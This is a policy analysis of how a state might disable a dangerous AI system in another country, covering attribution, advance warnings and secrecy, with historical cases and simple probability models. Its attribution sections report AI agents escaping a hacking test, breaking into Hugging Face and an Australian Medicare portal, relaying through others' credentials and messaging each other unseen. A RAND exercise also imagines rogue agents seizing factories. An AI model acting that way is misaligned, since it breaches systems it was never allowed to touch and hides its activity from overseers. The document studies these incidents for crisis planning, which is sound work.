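A compromise would be to let A's key start a countdown that B could cancel. If B's officials had an hour to object, A could still disable the chips in an emergency when those officials could not be reached, and B could stop an attack disguised as a safety measure. The countdown would not help if B believed the AI system was safe and canceled every time. B would also have to agree to buy chips with this function, and a government that shared the Chinese regulator's suspicions would probably look for chips without it.

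## Whether the host would blame the right party

B's ministers can judge A's motives only once they know that A was responsible. At first they know only that the army's logistics software has stopped. They then have to find out who or what caused the incident, which is called attribution, and they might conclude that it was A, a criminal gang, a runaway AI system or a broken pump. They could blame A for an outage it had nothing to do with, or mistake A's emergency takedown for an attack by another country.

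### Four causes that can look alike

The outage could be an accident, or the work of a rival state, the AI system itself, or a third party such as a criminal gang or another country. The first signs may be identical, because a data hall overheats and shuts down whether an intruder has switched off the cooling or a pump has failed. An AI system can also take machines down without anyone intending it. On 4 July 2026, a week before AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, agents overloaded a software service inside OpenAI and took it down. Staff found signs of an intrusion the next day, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet realize that the agents had been leaving each other messages.

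Investigators usually check for an accident first, because the evidence is close at hand. Engineers can look at temperature and power records, recent software updates and the equipment itself, and if they find a burst pipe, they may have their answer the same day. A shutdown command from a valid account takes longer to explain. Investigators have to find out who was using the account, and the connection often leads to another hacked computer instead of the attacker's own. They then compare the intruder's code and habits with earlier operations, while intelligence agencies search intercepted messages or ask their sources in the suspected government.

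A demand for money suggests criminals, but Russia's NotPetya malware also displayed a ransom note, even though victims who paid could not get their data back. To show that an AI system acted by itself, investigators need the operator's records of what it did and what people had told it to do. Without a record of those instructions, they could correctly conclude that an AI carried out an intrusion and still not know whether a government had directed it. More than one party can also contribute to an outage. If A halted only the AI system, and the operator's alarmed staff then cut power to the whole hall, both A and the staff would have contributed to the army's outage.

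This work can take weeks, but ministers have to decide much sooner whether to move forces, whom to accuse and what to tell the public. Even Britain's planned rules would give an operator 72 hours to send its full report. In the earlier example, B should go on alert once it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 5 percent, though no investigator would name a culprit with so little confidence.

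### RAND's exercises with an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on crisis exercises in which the players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. RAND ran the same scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation, and the format allowed for ten to sixteen players. They played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

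In the first of the game's two turns, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the United States. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody had established who was behind them. The players in all four runs discussed who was most likely responsible, and they wanted very different responses depending on the answer.

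| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Part they wanted China to play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example near Taiwan | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

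The players thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for China's help against an AI agent loose on the world's networks.

Although the players didn't know the culprit, they said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This counts against the optimistic view that doubt about the culprit gives a victim time to calm down. B's ministers might wait if they thought the damage was over, but probably not if they expected a second data center to fail that night.

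The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew. In every run the players now wanted international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted to strike back at the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. A government that had spent the previous week preparing to fight China would have had trouble getting China to cooperate.

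The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. B could take similar steps in the first hours without accusing anyone, such as disconnecting the affected hall and managing its army's supplies with paper records. However, cutting off more data centers would add to the disruption, and the players admitted they lacked a good list of what to disconnect.

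Four discussions are thin evidence of how a real government would behave. RAND's participant numbers add up to 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 analysts. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The researchers changed the scenario slightly between runs, worked from notes of the conversations, and did not report how many players favored each option. They also chose the scenario to explore loss of control, and its 26 deaths and worldwide attacks are far more severe than the failure of one data center.

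The second turn also gave the players the right answer. In a real crisis, B's investigators might still disagree after a week, and ministers who had publicly accused A might be reluctant to believe a report that cleared it. The exercises therefore show why attribution would matter to B's response, but they provide little evidence of whether B would blame the right party.

### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

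Investigators have faced both honest confusion and deliberate deception. The Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998 led senior American officials to fear an Iraqi attack. The United States was building up forces in the Gulf for possible air strikes over weapons inspections, the intruders had reached military logistics systems, and some of their connections ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. These facts made Iraq a plausible suspect but did not identify the intruders. Investigators took about a month to trace the intrusions to young hackers in California and Israel.

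B's officers would have the same kinds of clues. If their logistics software failed while A was moving troops, the timing and the target would both suggest that A was responsible. They would suggest this just as strongly if the actual cause were a failed pump at the data center.

The attackers who used the Olympic Destroyer malware planted misleading clues in it. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, it disrupted the official website, the Wi-Fi and the ticketing system. Some analysts found similarities to code that North Korean hackers had used, and others to Chinese tools. Later that month American officials told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In March researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged a hidden part of one file to match North Korean malware. In October 2020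 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

The deception failed within weeks, but a government that wanted to retaliate against North Korea on the first night would have found technical evidence to support it. A third country could try the same deception on A and B. If A had publicly discussed disabling AI systems in B, the third country could imitate A, which B would already have reason to suspect.

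### The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents show that the source of an incident can be hard to find even when no government or criminal is behind it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when agents escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. But leading Western AI models refused to help analyze it because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a Chinese model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 log events.

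On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes days of speculation. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents had used someone else's account on another service as a relay, so following the traffic could have led investigators to the wrong party.

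Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role partly by accident. On 19 July, it began investigating suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its agents had found. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them, which led OpenAI to realize that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

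Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged earlier signs of trouble in its own report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company had missed several of them.

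By then another OpenAI agent, assigned to research public spending on medicine, had entered an Australian government system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It reached some non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government's systems failed to detect the intrusion.

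Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister presented to parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The news took nine days in all to reach the Prime Minister's office. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts."

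| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | After OpenAI's email in September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned the source | 21 July | 24 September |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer." Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, who said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" but called the impact "relatively minor." A government statement in November referred to "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites." Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay, and ministers set up a taskforce to consider, among other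 things, whether anyone had broken the law. None of these statements accused the American government.

This is mildly encouraging for A, because a government publicly described an unauthorized foreign intrusion as an AI system's act. But Australia is a close American ally, and its services kept running. It also never had to guess who was responsible, because OpenAI reported and explained the intrusion in its first email. If Services Australia had found an unknown intruder in June, its investigators would have had to consider criminals and hostile states too. If the company had been Chinese, ministers might have been slower to believe that the intrusion was unintentional.

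Little independent evidence has emerged since, so the public account still depends mainly on what OpenAI and ministers have said. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

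To help Australia learn of such incidents sooner, Albanese plans a law next year that would make AI companies report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A parliamentary committee went further and recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). B could pass a similar law, but the law would have little power over a company in A that did no business in B. Even a willing company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion.

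### An unrelated outage during a crisis

Suppose A has said publicly that it may have to halt a dangerous AI system in B, and relations have become tense. B has 40 large data centers, as in the earlier example, and each has a serious accidental outage once every four years on average. B should expect 40 × ¼ × 14/365, or about 0.38, accidental outages in any two-week period. If the outages happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 percent. About a third of two-week crises would therefore include an outage that looked suspicious but had nothing to do with A.

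B's suspicion would depend on how likely it thought a takedown was. In quiet times, it might put the chance that A would disable one of B's data centers in a given fortnight at 1 in 1,000. If an outage happened and B considered only A and an accident as causes, it would put the probability that A was responsible at about 0.3 percent. After A's public statement, B might put the chance of a takedown at 1 in 5, which would raise the probability that A caused a given outage to about 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.38), or 34 percent. An accident would still be more likely, but if B treated a takedown as the start of an attack, 34 percent would be far above its threshold for going on alert. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how A's statement alone could lead B to treat an ordinary breakdown as a possible attack.

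A's secret access could make this worse. If the cooling failed in a data center where A had kept a foothold for emergencies, B's investigators might search the machines and find the foothold. They would be right that A had broken in, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that A had also caused the failure. B would then be unlikely to believe A's truthful denial.

Even without such a discovery, a denial may be weak evidence. If B expects A to deny everything, guilty or not, B's estimate stays at 34 percent. A denial would be stronger evidence of innocence if A had promised to announce every takedown immediately. Suppose B thought A would keep that promise four times out of five and otherwise deny responsibility. A denial would then be five times as likely from an innocent A as from a guilty one, and B's estimate would fall to about 9 percent. That is still above the threshold for an alert, but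 low enough that a convincing report from the cooling engineers could settle the matter.

A can't prove that it did nothing, but it might help B find the real cause. If a faulty software update had also shut down data centers in A, A could share its failure reports, and B could check whether it had installed the same update. If A's intelligence agencies knew that a criminal gang was responsible, they could tell B which servers to examine, though they might have to risk exposing a source. Either would help more than a denial alone, especially on the first day. Once B's ministers had accused A in public, they would lose face by retracting the accusation.

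A's government may also not know who caused the outage. It might have been an AI agent belonging to one of the country's own companies, and the company might take weeks to notice, as OpenAI did. If A firmly denied that anyone in the country was involved and the company later admitted responsibility, B would probably mistake A's error for a lie. A would do better at first to deny only that its own forces and agencies were involved, which it could vouch for, and to say that it was asking its AI companies to check their systems.

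## Whether to warn the host first

If A told B about the takedown before the machines stopped, B could work out who was responsible much more easily. B's duty officer could learn within minutes why the logistics software had failed. B might even shut the AI system down itself.

But B could also use the time against A. It could post guards at the building, close the network routes that A's operatives planned to use, or move the AI system's weights to a site A didn't know about. An official might tip off the company. If the AI system could read the company's email, it might learn of the warning too and copy itself elsewhere. B could cause this even while trying to help, for example if a ministry forwarded A's message to the company's ordinary email address.

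### A simple model

Suppose the AI system will do harm L if nobody stops it, and escalation between state A and host state B would do harm W. An unannounced takedown by A has a chance s of stopping the system and a chance e of causing escalation. If A warns B instead, B acts in time with probability p. Assume for now that a warning cannot cause escalation, and that A does nothing more if B fails to act.

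The expected harm is (1 − s)L + eW without a warning and (1 − p)L with one. Warning is therefore better when

p > s − e × W/L.

If s is 0.8, e is 0.2, and escalation would be as harmful as the AI system, A should warn B when the chance that B will act in time is above 0.6. If escalation would be three times as harmful as the AI system, the threshold falls to 0.2. At four times, it falls to zero, because an unannounced takedown would then do as much expected harm as leaving the AI system alone.

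The formula gives different advice for different hosts. The table keeps s at 0.8, and its other figures are invented.

| Host | e | W/L | Threshold for p | Likely p | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally | 0.02 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.9 | Warn |
| Nuclear-armed rival | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Warn |
| Weak, unfriendly state | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.2 | Don't warn |

A rival is less likely than an ally to act on a warning, but it is also more dangerous to surprise, so A should warn both. Under the formula, surprise is the better choice mainly against countries that would neither help nor retaliate. A should be wary of this result because the formula leaves out the harm to B's other tenants and the reaction of other governments. It also assumes that A is right about the danger, which B might have been able to check if warned.

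A warning could also cause escalation if B's ministers took it as a threat. If the chance of this is w, the threshold becomes s − (e − w) × W/L. A 5 percent chance would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.35 in the case where escalation is three times as harmful as the AI system.

### A deadline followed by action

A could set B a short deadline and carry out the takedown itself if B misses it. The late takedown would be less likely to work, because B or the AI system would have had time to prepare. If its chance of success is s₂ and its chance of causing escalation is e₂, the expected harm with a warning is (1 − p) × [(1 − s₂)L + e₂W].

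It is hard to say whether e₂ would be higher or lower than e, because ministers who had refused A's request would be angrier but less afraid of an invasion. The table shows how high p must be for a warning to be better than surprise if s₂ is 0.5.

| A's plan if B does not act | Threshold when W = L | Threshold when W = 3L |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Act late, with e₂ at 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
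| Act late, with e₂ at 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Act late, with e₂ at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

When escalation is as harmful as the AI system, the fallback makes a warning more attractive in every row. When escalation is three times as harmful, the last two thresholds exceed 0.2, because a late takedown would do more expected harm than doing nothing. A would then be better off letting the deadline pass, and if B realized this, it would have less reason to comply.

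The length of the deadline matters too. Suppose B acts in time with probability 0.2 if it has one hour, 0.4 if it has three and 0.5 if it has six, and A's chance of success afterwards is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. If e₂ is 0.2 and W equals L, the expected harm is 0.40L, 0.36L and 0.40L. Acting without warning also gives an expected harm of 0.40L, so only the three-hour deadline improves on it.

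A could reduce the risk of delay by asking B for a small step first. For example, A could ask B to cut the AI system's outside connections within 15 minutes, then check whether the system's traffic had stopped. If it had, A could safely give B longer to investigate; otherwise, A would know early that the warning was failing.

### Bin Laden, Al Udeid and the Norwegian rocket

In May 2011 American special forces flew into Pakistan by helicopter and killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad. The United States had not told the Pakistani government in advance. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, explained afterwards that the Pakistanis "might alert the targets." Pakistan scrambled fighter jets, but too late to intercept the helicopters, and America's top military officer telephoned Pakistan's army chief within hours.

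Pakistan's parliament condemned the raid and relations got worse, but Pakistan did not use force. This is decent evidence that even a nuclear-armed host may not respond with force to a short, unannounced operation. The raid probably understates the danger in B's case, because Pakistan's government was embarrassed but its army lost nothing it relied on. The argument for secrecy is at least as strong for an AI system, because it could leave faster than a person could.

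In June 2025, after the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran warned Washington before firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the "early notice" and said it had prevented any deaths. The Americans had already moved aircraft away, and air defenses shot down nearly all the missiles, though one hit a dome that housed communications equipment. Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran later the same day.

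Iran's advance notice of its strike in Qatar helped to show that it wanted to end the exchange. Qatar still condemned the strike as a violation of its sovereignty, so a warning may make a host less afraid without making it less angry. Iran could risk giving notice because the attack could serve its purpose without doing much damage, whereas a takedown fails if the AI system keeps running.

In the Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995, Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews who took the rocket for a possible American missile. Similarly, A's warning could reach B's foreign ministry but not the duty officer at the army's logistics desk.

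### Launch notices and hotlines

Governments already warn each other about some alarming but harmless events. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through centers that both countries staff around the clock. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement for missile tests.

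An officer who sees a missile launch can compare it with the advance notice. A could give B a similar notice stating which machines it would stop and when, so that B could check whether anything else had failed. But launch notices work partly because they are routine and the receiving country loses nothing from the launch. A takedown would be rare and unwelcome, and 24 hours' notice would often be too long.

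In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents. They set up a voice line between senior cyber officials in the White House and the Kremlin, and agreed to send urgent questions about hacking through the centers that handle missile notices. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the link between those centers to complain about Russian interference in the American election. The Washington Post later reported that Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

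The link therefore delivered the message but did not produce a timely answer. That would be a serious problem if A needed B to shut the AI system down within three hours. It would matter less if A only wanted to tell B that a takedown was under way, since A could go ahead without a reply.

China has sometimes not answered when American officials tried to reach it. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing tried for hours to reach Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to China had "rung in an empty room" when the Americans used it. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

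One common explanation is that Chinese officers need approval from political leaders before they can say anything. Another is that Beijing thinks dependable hotlines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. If the second is right, better equipment would not help much. Chinese officials could likewise object that a line for takedown warnings would make takedowns easier to carry out.

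### The US–China channel for AI incidents

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the closest existing arrangement to the one A and B would need. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. His words suggest the line was not yet working.

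The public descriptions leave out much of what B's duty officer would need to know. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. The hotline might cover an AI agent that had escaped from an American company but not an American plan to disable an AI system in China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, called the hotline a step in the right direction but thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that AI agents entering its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

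Economic officials have led the US-China AI talks so far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Such officials can probably reach their presidents quickly, but they don't command radar crews or run army logistics. If the incident channel ends in their offices, a warning could get stuck there, much as Norway's notice did.

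The armed forces have held separate talks, including the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication, in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A month later, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The two militaries also discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, under a 1998 agreement. But UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes that those meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Since a political dispute closed this channel for 20 months, it might well be closed when A needs it.

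The next AI exchange was due by the end of November, but neither government appears to have confirmed by early December that it took place, though it could have happened quietly. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the exchange as scheduled for that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

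Bessent later told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If both countries kept to it, a person would at least have a chance to read A's message before B's forces responded.

### Notice before, during or after

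A could also time the notice so that B learns the reason for the outage but has no chance to prevent it.

| When A tells B | What B can do with the notice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before | Shut the AI system down, move other work, or shield the site | The warning leaks or the AI system spreads |
| As the takedown begins | Switch to backups and check what A says it is stopping | The message reaches the wrong office |
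| Within an hour afterwards | Call off an alert and correct a mistaken accusation | B has already moved its forces or blamed another country |

Notifying B during the takedown preserves most of the advantage of surprise. If the message names the machines before B's own staff have reported the failure, B has good reason to believe that the sender is responsible and can stop looking for a criminal gang or a broken pump. Early notice doesn't rule out sabotage, since a saboteur could send the same message, but it is modest evidence against an invasion, because a state starting a war would usually want its enemy to stay confused.

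A would have to send the notice through a channel B could authenticate, or a third country could forge a notice. The notice should also reach B's military operations center and its cyber agency at the same time, in case one was slow to pass it on. It would be much less useful if the takedown took several hours, because B could then interfere before A had finished.

Telling the host afterwards is safest for A's operation, and can still help if A does it quickly. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. India did not acknowledge the mistake until two days later, after Pakistan had announced the incident, and Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the missile was unarmed and killed nobody. If India had told Pakistan while the missile was still in the air, Pakistani officers would not have had to guess what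 it was carrying.

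## Whether to act secretly or openly

A state that disables a foreign data center could tell the host country's ministers everything about the takedown and say nothing in public. The ministers would know why their army's logistics software had stopped, but voters would know only that a data center had gone down. If the state responsible announced the takedown instead, the host would lose the same machines, but its government would have to choose a response under public scrutiny.

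Publicity makes it harder for the host state's ministers to hold back. Domestic opponents can ask why a foreign power could switch off the army's software without consequences, and other governments may conclude that they could do the same. Doing nothing is easier if ministers can deny the event or pass it off as minor.

### Carson's theory of collusion

In *Secret Wars*, Carson (2018) argues that governments often hide their part in foreign wars to keep those wars small. In the Korean War, for example, the Soviet Union secretly deployed an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. American intelligence soon detected them, but Washington kept the secret too. Carson calls this "collusion," by which he mostly means tacit cooperation, according to a review in Lawfare.

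He gives two reasons for it. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down their airmen, hawks in Washington would have had a strong argument for a wider war. Secrecy also let the two governments signal to each other. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, explains that a state which accepts the cost of hiding its role shows that it wants to keep the conflict limited. A rival that declines to exploit what it knows shows the same. The secret is mostly kept from the public, because rival governments usually find out, according to War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?*

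The theory fits 12 of the 16 interventions that Carson studied, but it requires both governments to want to avoid a large war and to fear that they could start one by accident. Other governments that know the secret must keep it too. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler adds that the stakes must be moderate. He thinks the great powers fought secretly in places where they could accept losing, and would not expect them to do so in a war over Taiwan.

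By that standard, B might well help hide the loss of one company's AI system, but probably not the loss of a program it had staked its future on. Carson's cases also concern rivals intervening in other countries' wars. Soviet pilots over Korea did not attack the United States itself, whereas A would be disabling machines on B's soil.

Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that secrecy is as attractive to elected leaders as Carson suggests. A leader who hides a firm response looks passive, and if the secret gets out, voters may feel the leader evaded democratic checks. Carson replies that leaders can combine a mild public response with a stronger secret one, and can brief hawkish legislators privately. B's ministers could, for example, publicly announce tighter security for data centers while protesting to A in secret.

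### Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor

On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. Israeli and American intelligence believed it housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor that could make plutonium for weapons. The strike resembles a takedown in that Israel hit a single facility to remove a danger and then stopped. Israel officially said nothing. According to J-Wire's *Israel officially confirms 2007 strike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor*, officials later said they had stayed silent to let President Bashar Assad save face and to avoid escalation, a year after Israel's war in Lebanon.

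Israel's silence let Assad decide how serious the raid should sound, though he did not hide it completely. Ynetnews recounts that Syria first said Israeli planes had entered its airspace and been driven away. Assad then claimed that they had hit a deserted military camp, and later reserved the right to respond, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb." Ten years later, he still had not responded.

Israel may also have reassured Assad privately. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked his Turkish counterpart to tell Assad that Israel planned no further attack and would not draw attention to this one if Syria also kept quiet.

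But Assad had his own reasons to keep quiet. Syria had not declared the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and CTech's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* notes that Israeli analysts expected him to cover up both that failure and his humiliation. Syria's armed forces were also much weaker than Israel's. Any of these might have restrained him even if Israel had boasted.

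Later disclosures help a little to distinguish between the explanations. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* reports that American officials described the reactor publicly in April 2008 and that the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Israel admitted the strike in March 2018, and Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence* reports that Damascus still said nothing. If only Israeli silence had restrained Assad, the American disclosure should have risked provoking retaliation. But seven months had passed by then, and an Israeli announcement on the first morning might have had a very different effect. The Israeli military was preparing for retaliation at the time of the strike, so it was not confident that silence would be enough.

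B would share Assad's motive if its AI project was secret or broke a promise to other countries. It might also want to hide how much its army relied on a rented data hall. If the AI system belonged to an ordinary company that had broken no rules, B would have much less to hide and might prefer to complain publicly.

### Stuxnet before and after its discovery

The Stuxnet malware made Iranian centrifuges fail while showing their operators normal readings, so engineers could easily suspect bad parts or their own mistakes rather than an attack. As long as Iran took the failures for a technical problem, it had no reason to retaliate. Mehta and two coauthors (2025) present a formal model, inspired by the case, in which secret sabotage makes a state underestimate its own chances of success and can lead it to abandon a project.

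Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet malware in June 2010. That November, Iranian President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad played down the damage, acknowledging that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. An Iranian military official blamed the United States and Israel the following April. In June 2012, The New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the attacks and that Israel had helped. Neither government has officially confirmed its involvement.

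Iran did not respond with force at any of these stages. Loudermilk (2019), in *Iran Crisis Moves Into Cyberspace*, notes that Iran had previously retaliated against the United States by hacking. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over a campaign that disrupted American banks' websites from late 2011 to mid-2013. Some American officials believed the campaign was partly revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran was also facing heavy new sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the exposure contributed. The modest damage and the danger of war with the United States would have encouraged restraint in any case.

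A could not safely copy the secret phase of Stuxnet. If B's company thought a fault had crashed its dangerous AI system, its engineers would fix the fault and restart it. A would have to keep breaking the system or destroy every copy. To prevent a restart, A needs somebody in B to know that the system is dangerous, so A can hide the takedown from the public but not from everyone in B.

### What the public would demand

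In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues tested how the public reacts to attacks on infrastructure. They recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel and showed most of them realistic television news reports about an attack on a railway. In some versions a train derailed and seven passengers died. In others the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attack was either cyber or conventional, and in the cyber versions nobody had yet identified the attacker. Participants then rated their support for retaliatory cyber and missile strikes from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely).

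| Attack in the news report | United States | Britain | Israel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, seven deaths | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Cyber, seven deaths | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Conventional, money stolen | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Cyber, money stolen | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |

After adjusting for differences between participants, support was 0.39 points lower for the cyber theft than for the deadly conventional attack, while the deadly cyber attack did not differ significantly from the deadly conventional one. The researchers conclude that a cyberattack provokes people as much as conventional terrorism only if it kills. But the effects are small, and the American sample showed no significant difference between the four attacks. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support by about 0.25 points, so a modest difference in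 politics mattered more than whether the attack was cyber or conventional.

A takedown that killed nobody would therefore probably produce fairly weak public demand for strikes, even if everyone knew about it. That makes secrecy less valuable to A than Carson's theory might suggest. Secrecy would matter more if patients died because a hospital lost its records, but deaths would also be harder to hide.

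*Denying the Obvious* tested denial directly in another set of experiments. In one, 954 Americans read that Iranian ships had apparently sunk two American oil tankers, and that Iran either claimed responsibility or denied it. The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale, and support for air strikes fell by 22 percent. Participants who read the denial were less sure who was to blame, less worried about America's reputation and less insulted. The effect was about 50 percent larger when the attacker was Qatar, a friendlier country. But when the researchers added satellite images, eyewitnesses and intelligence from several governments, the effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of a Russian attack on a NATO base had found no significant effect.

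So A's denial might calm B's public if the evidence against A was thin. But the study compared denial with a bare claim of responsibility. None of the participants read that the attacker had acted to prevent a disaster or had offered help and compensation, so an open takedown with a good explanation might provoke less anger than Iran's admission did.

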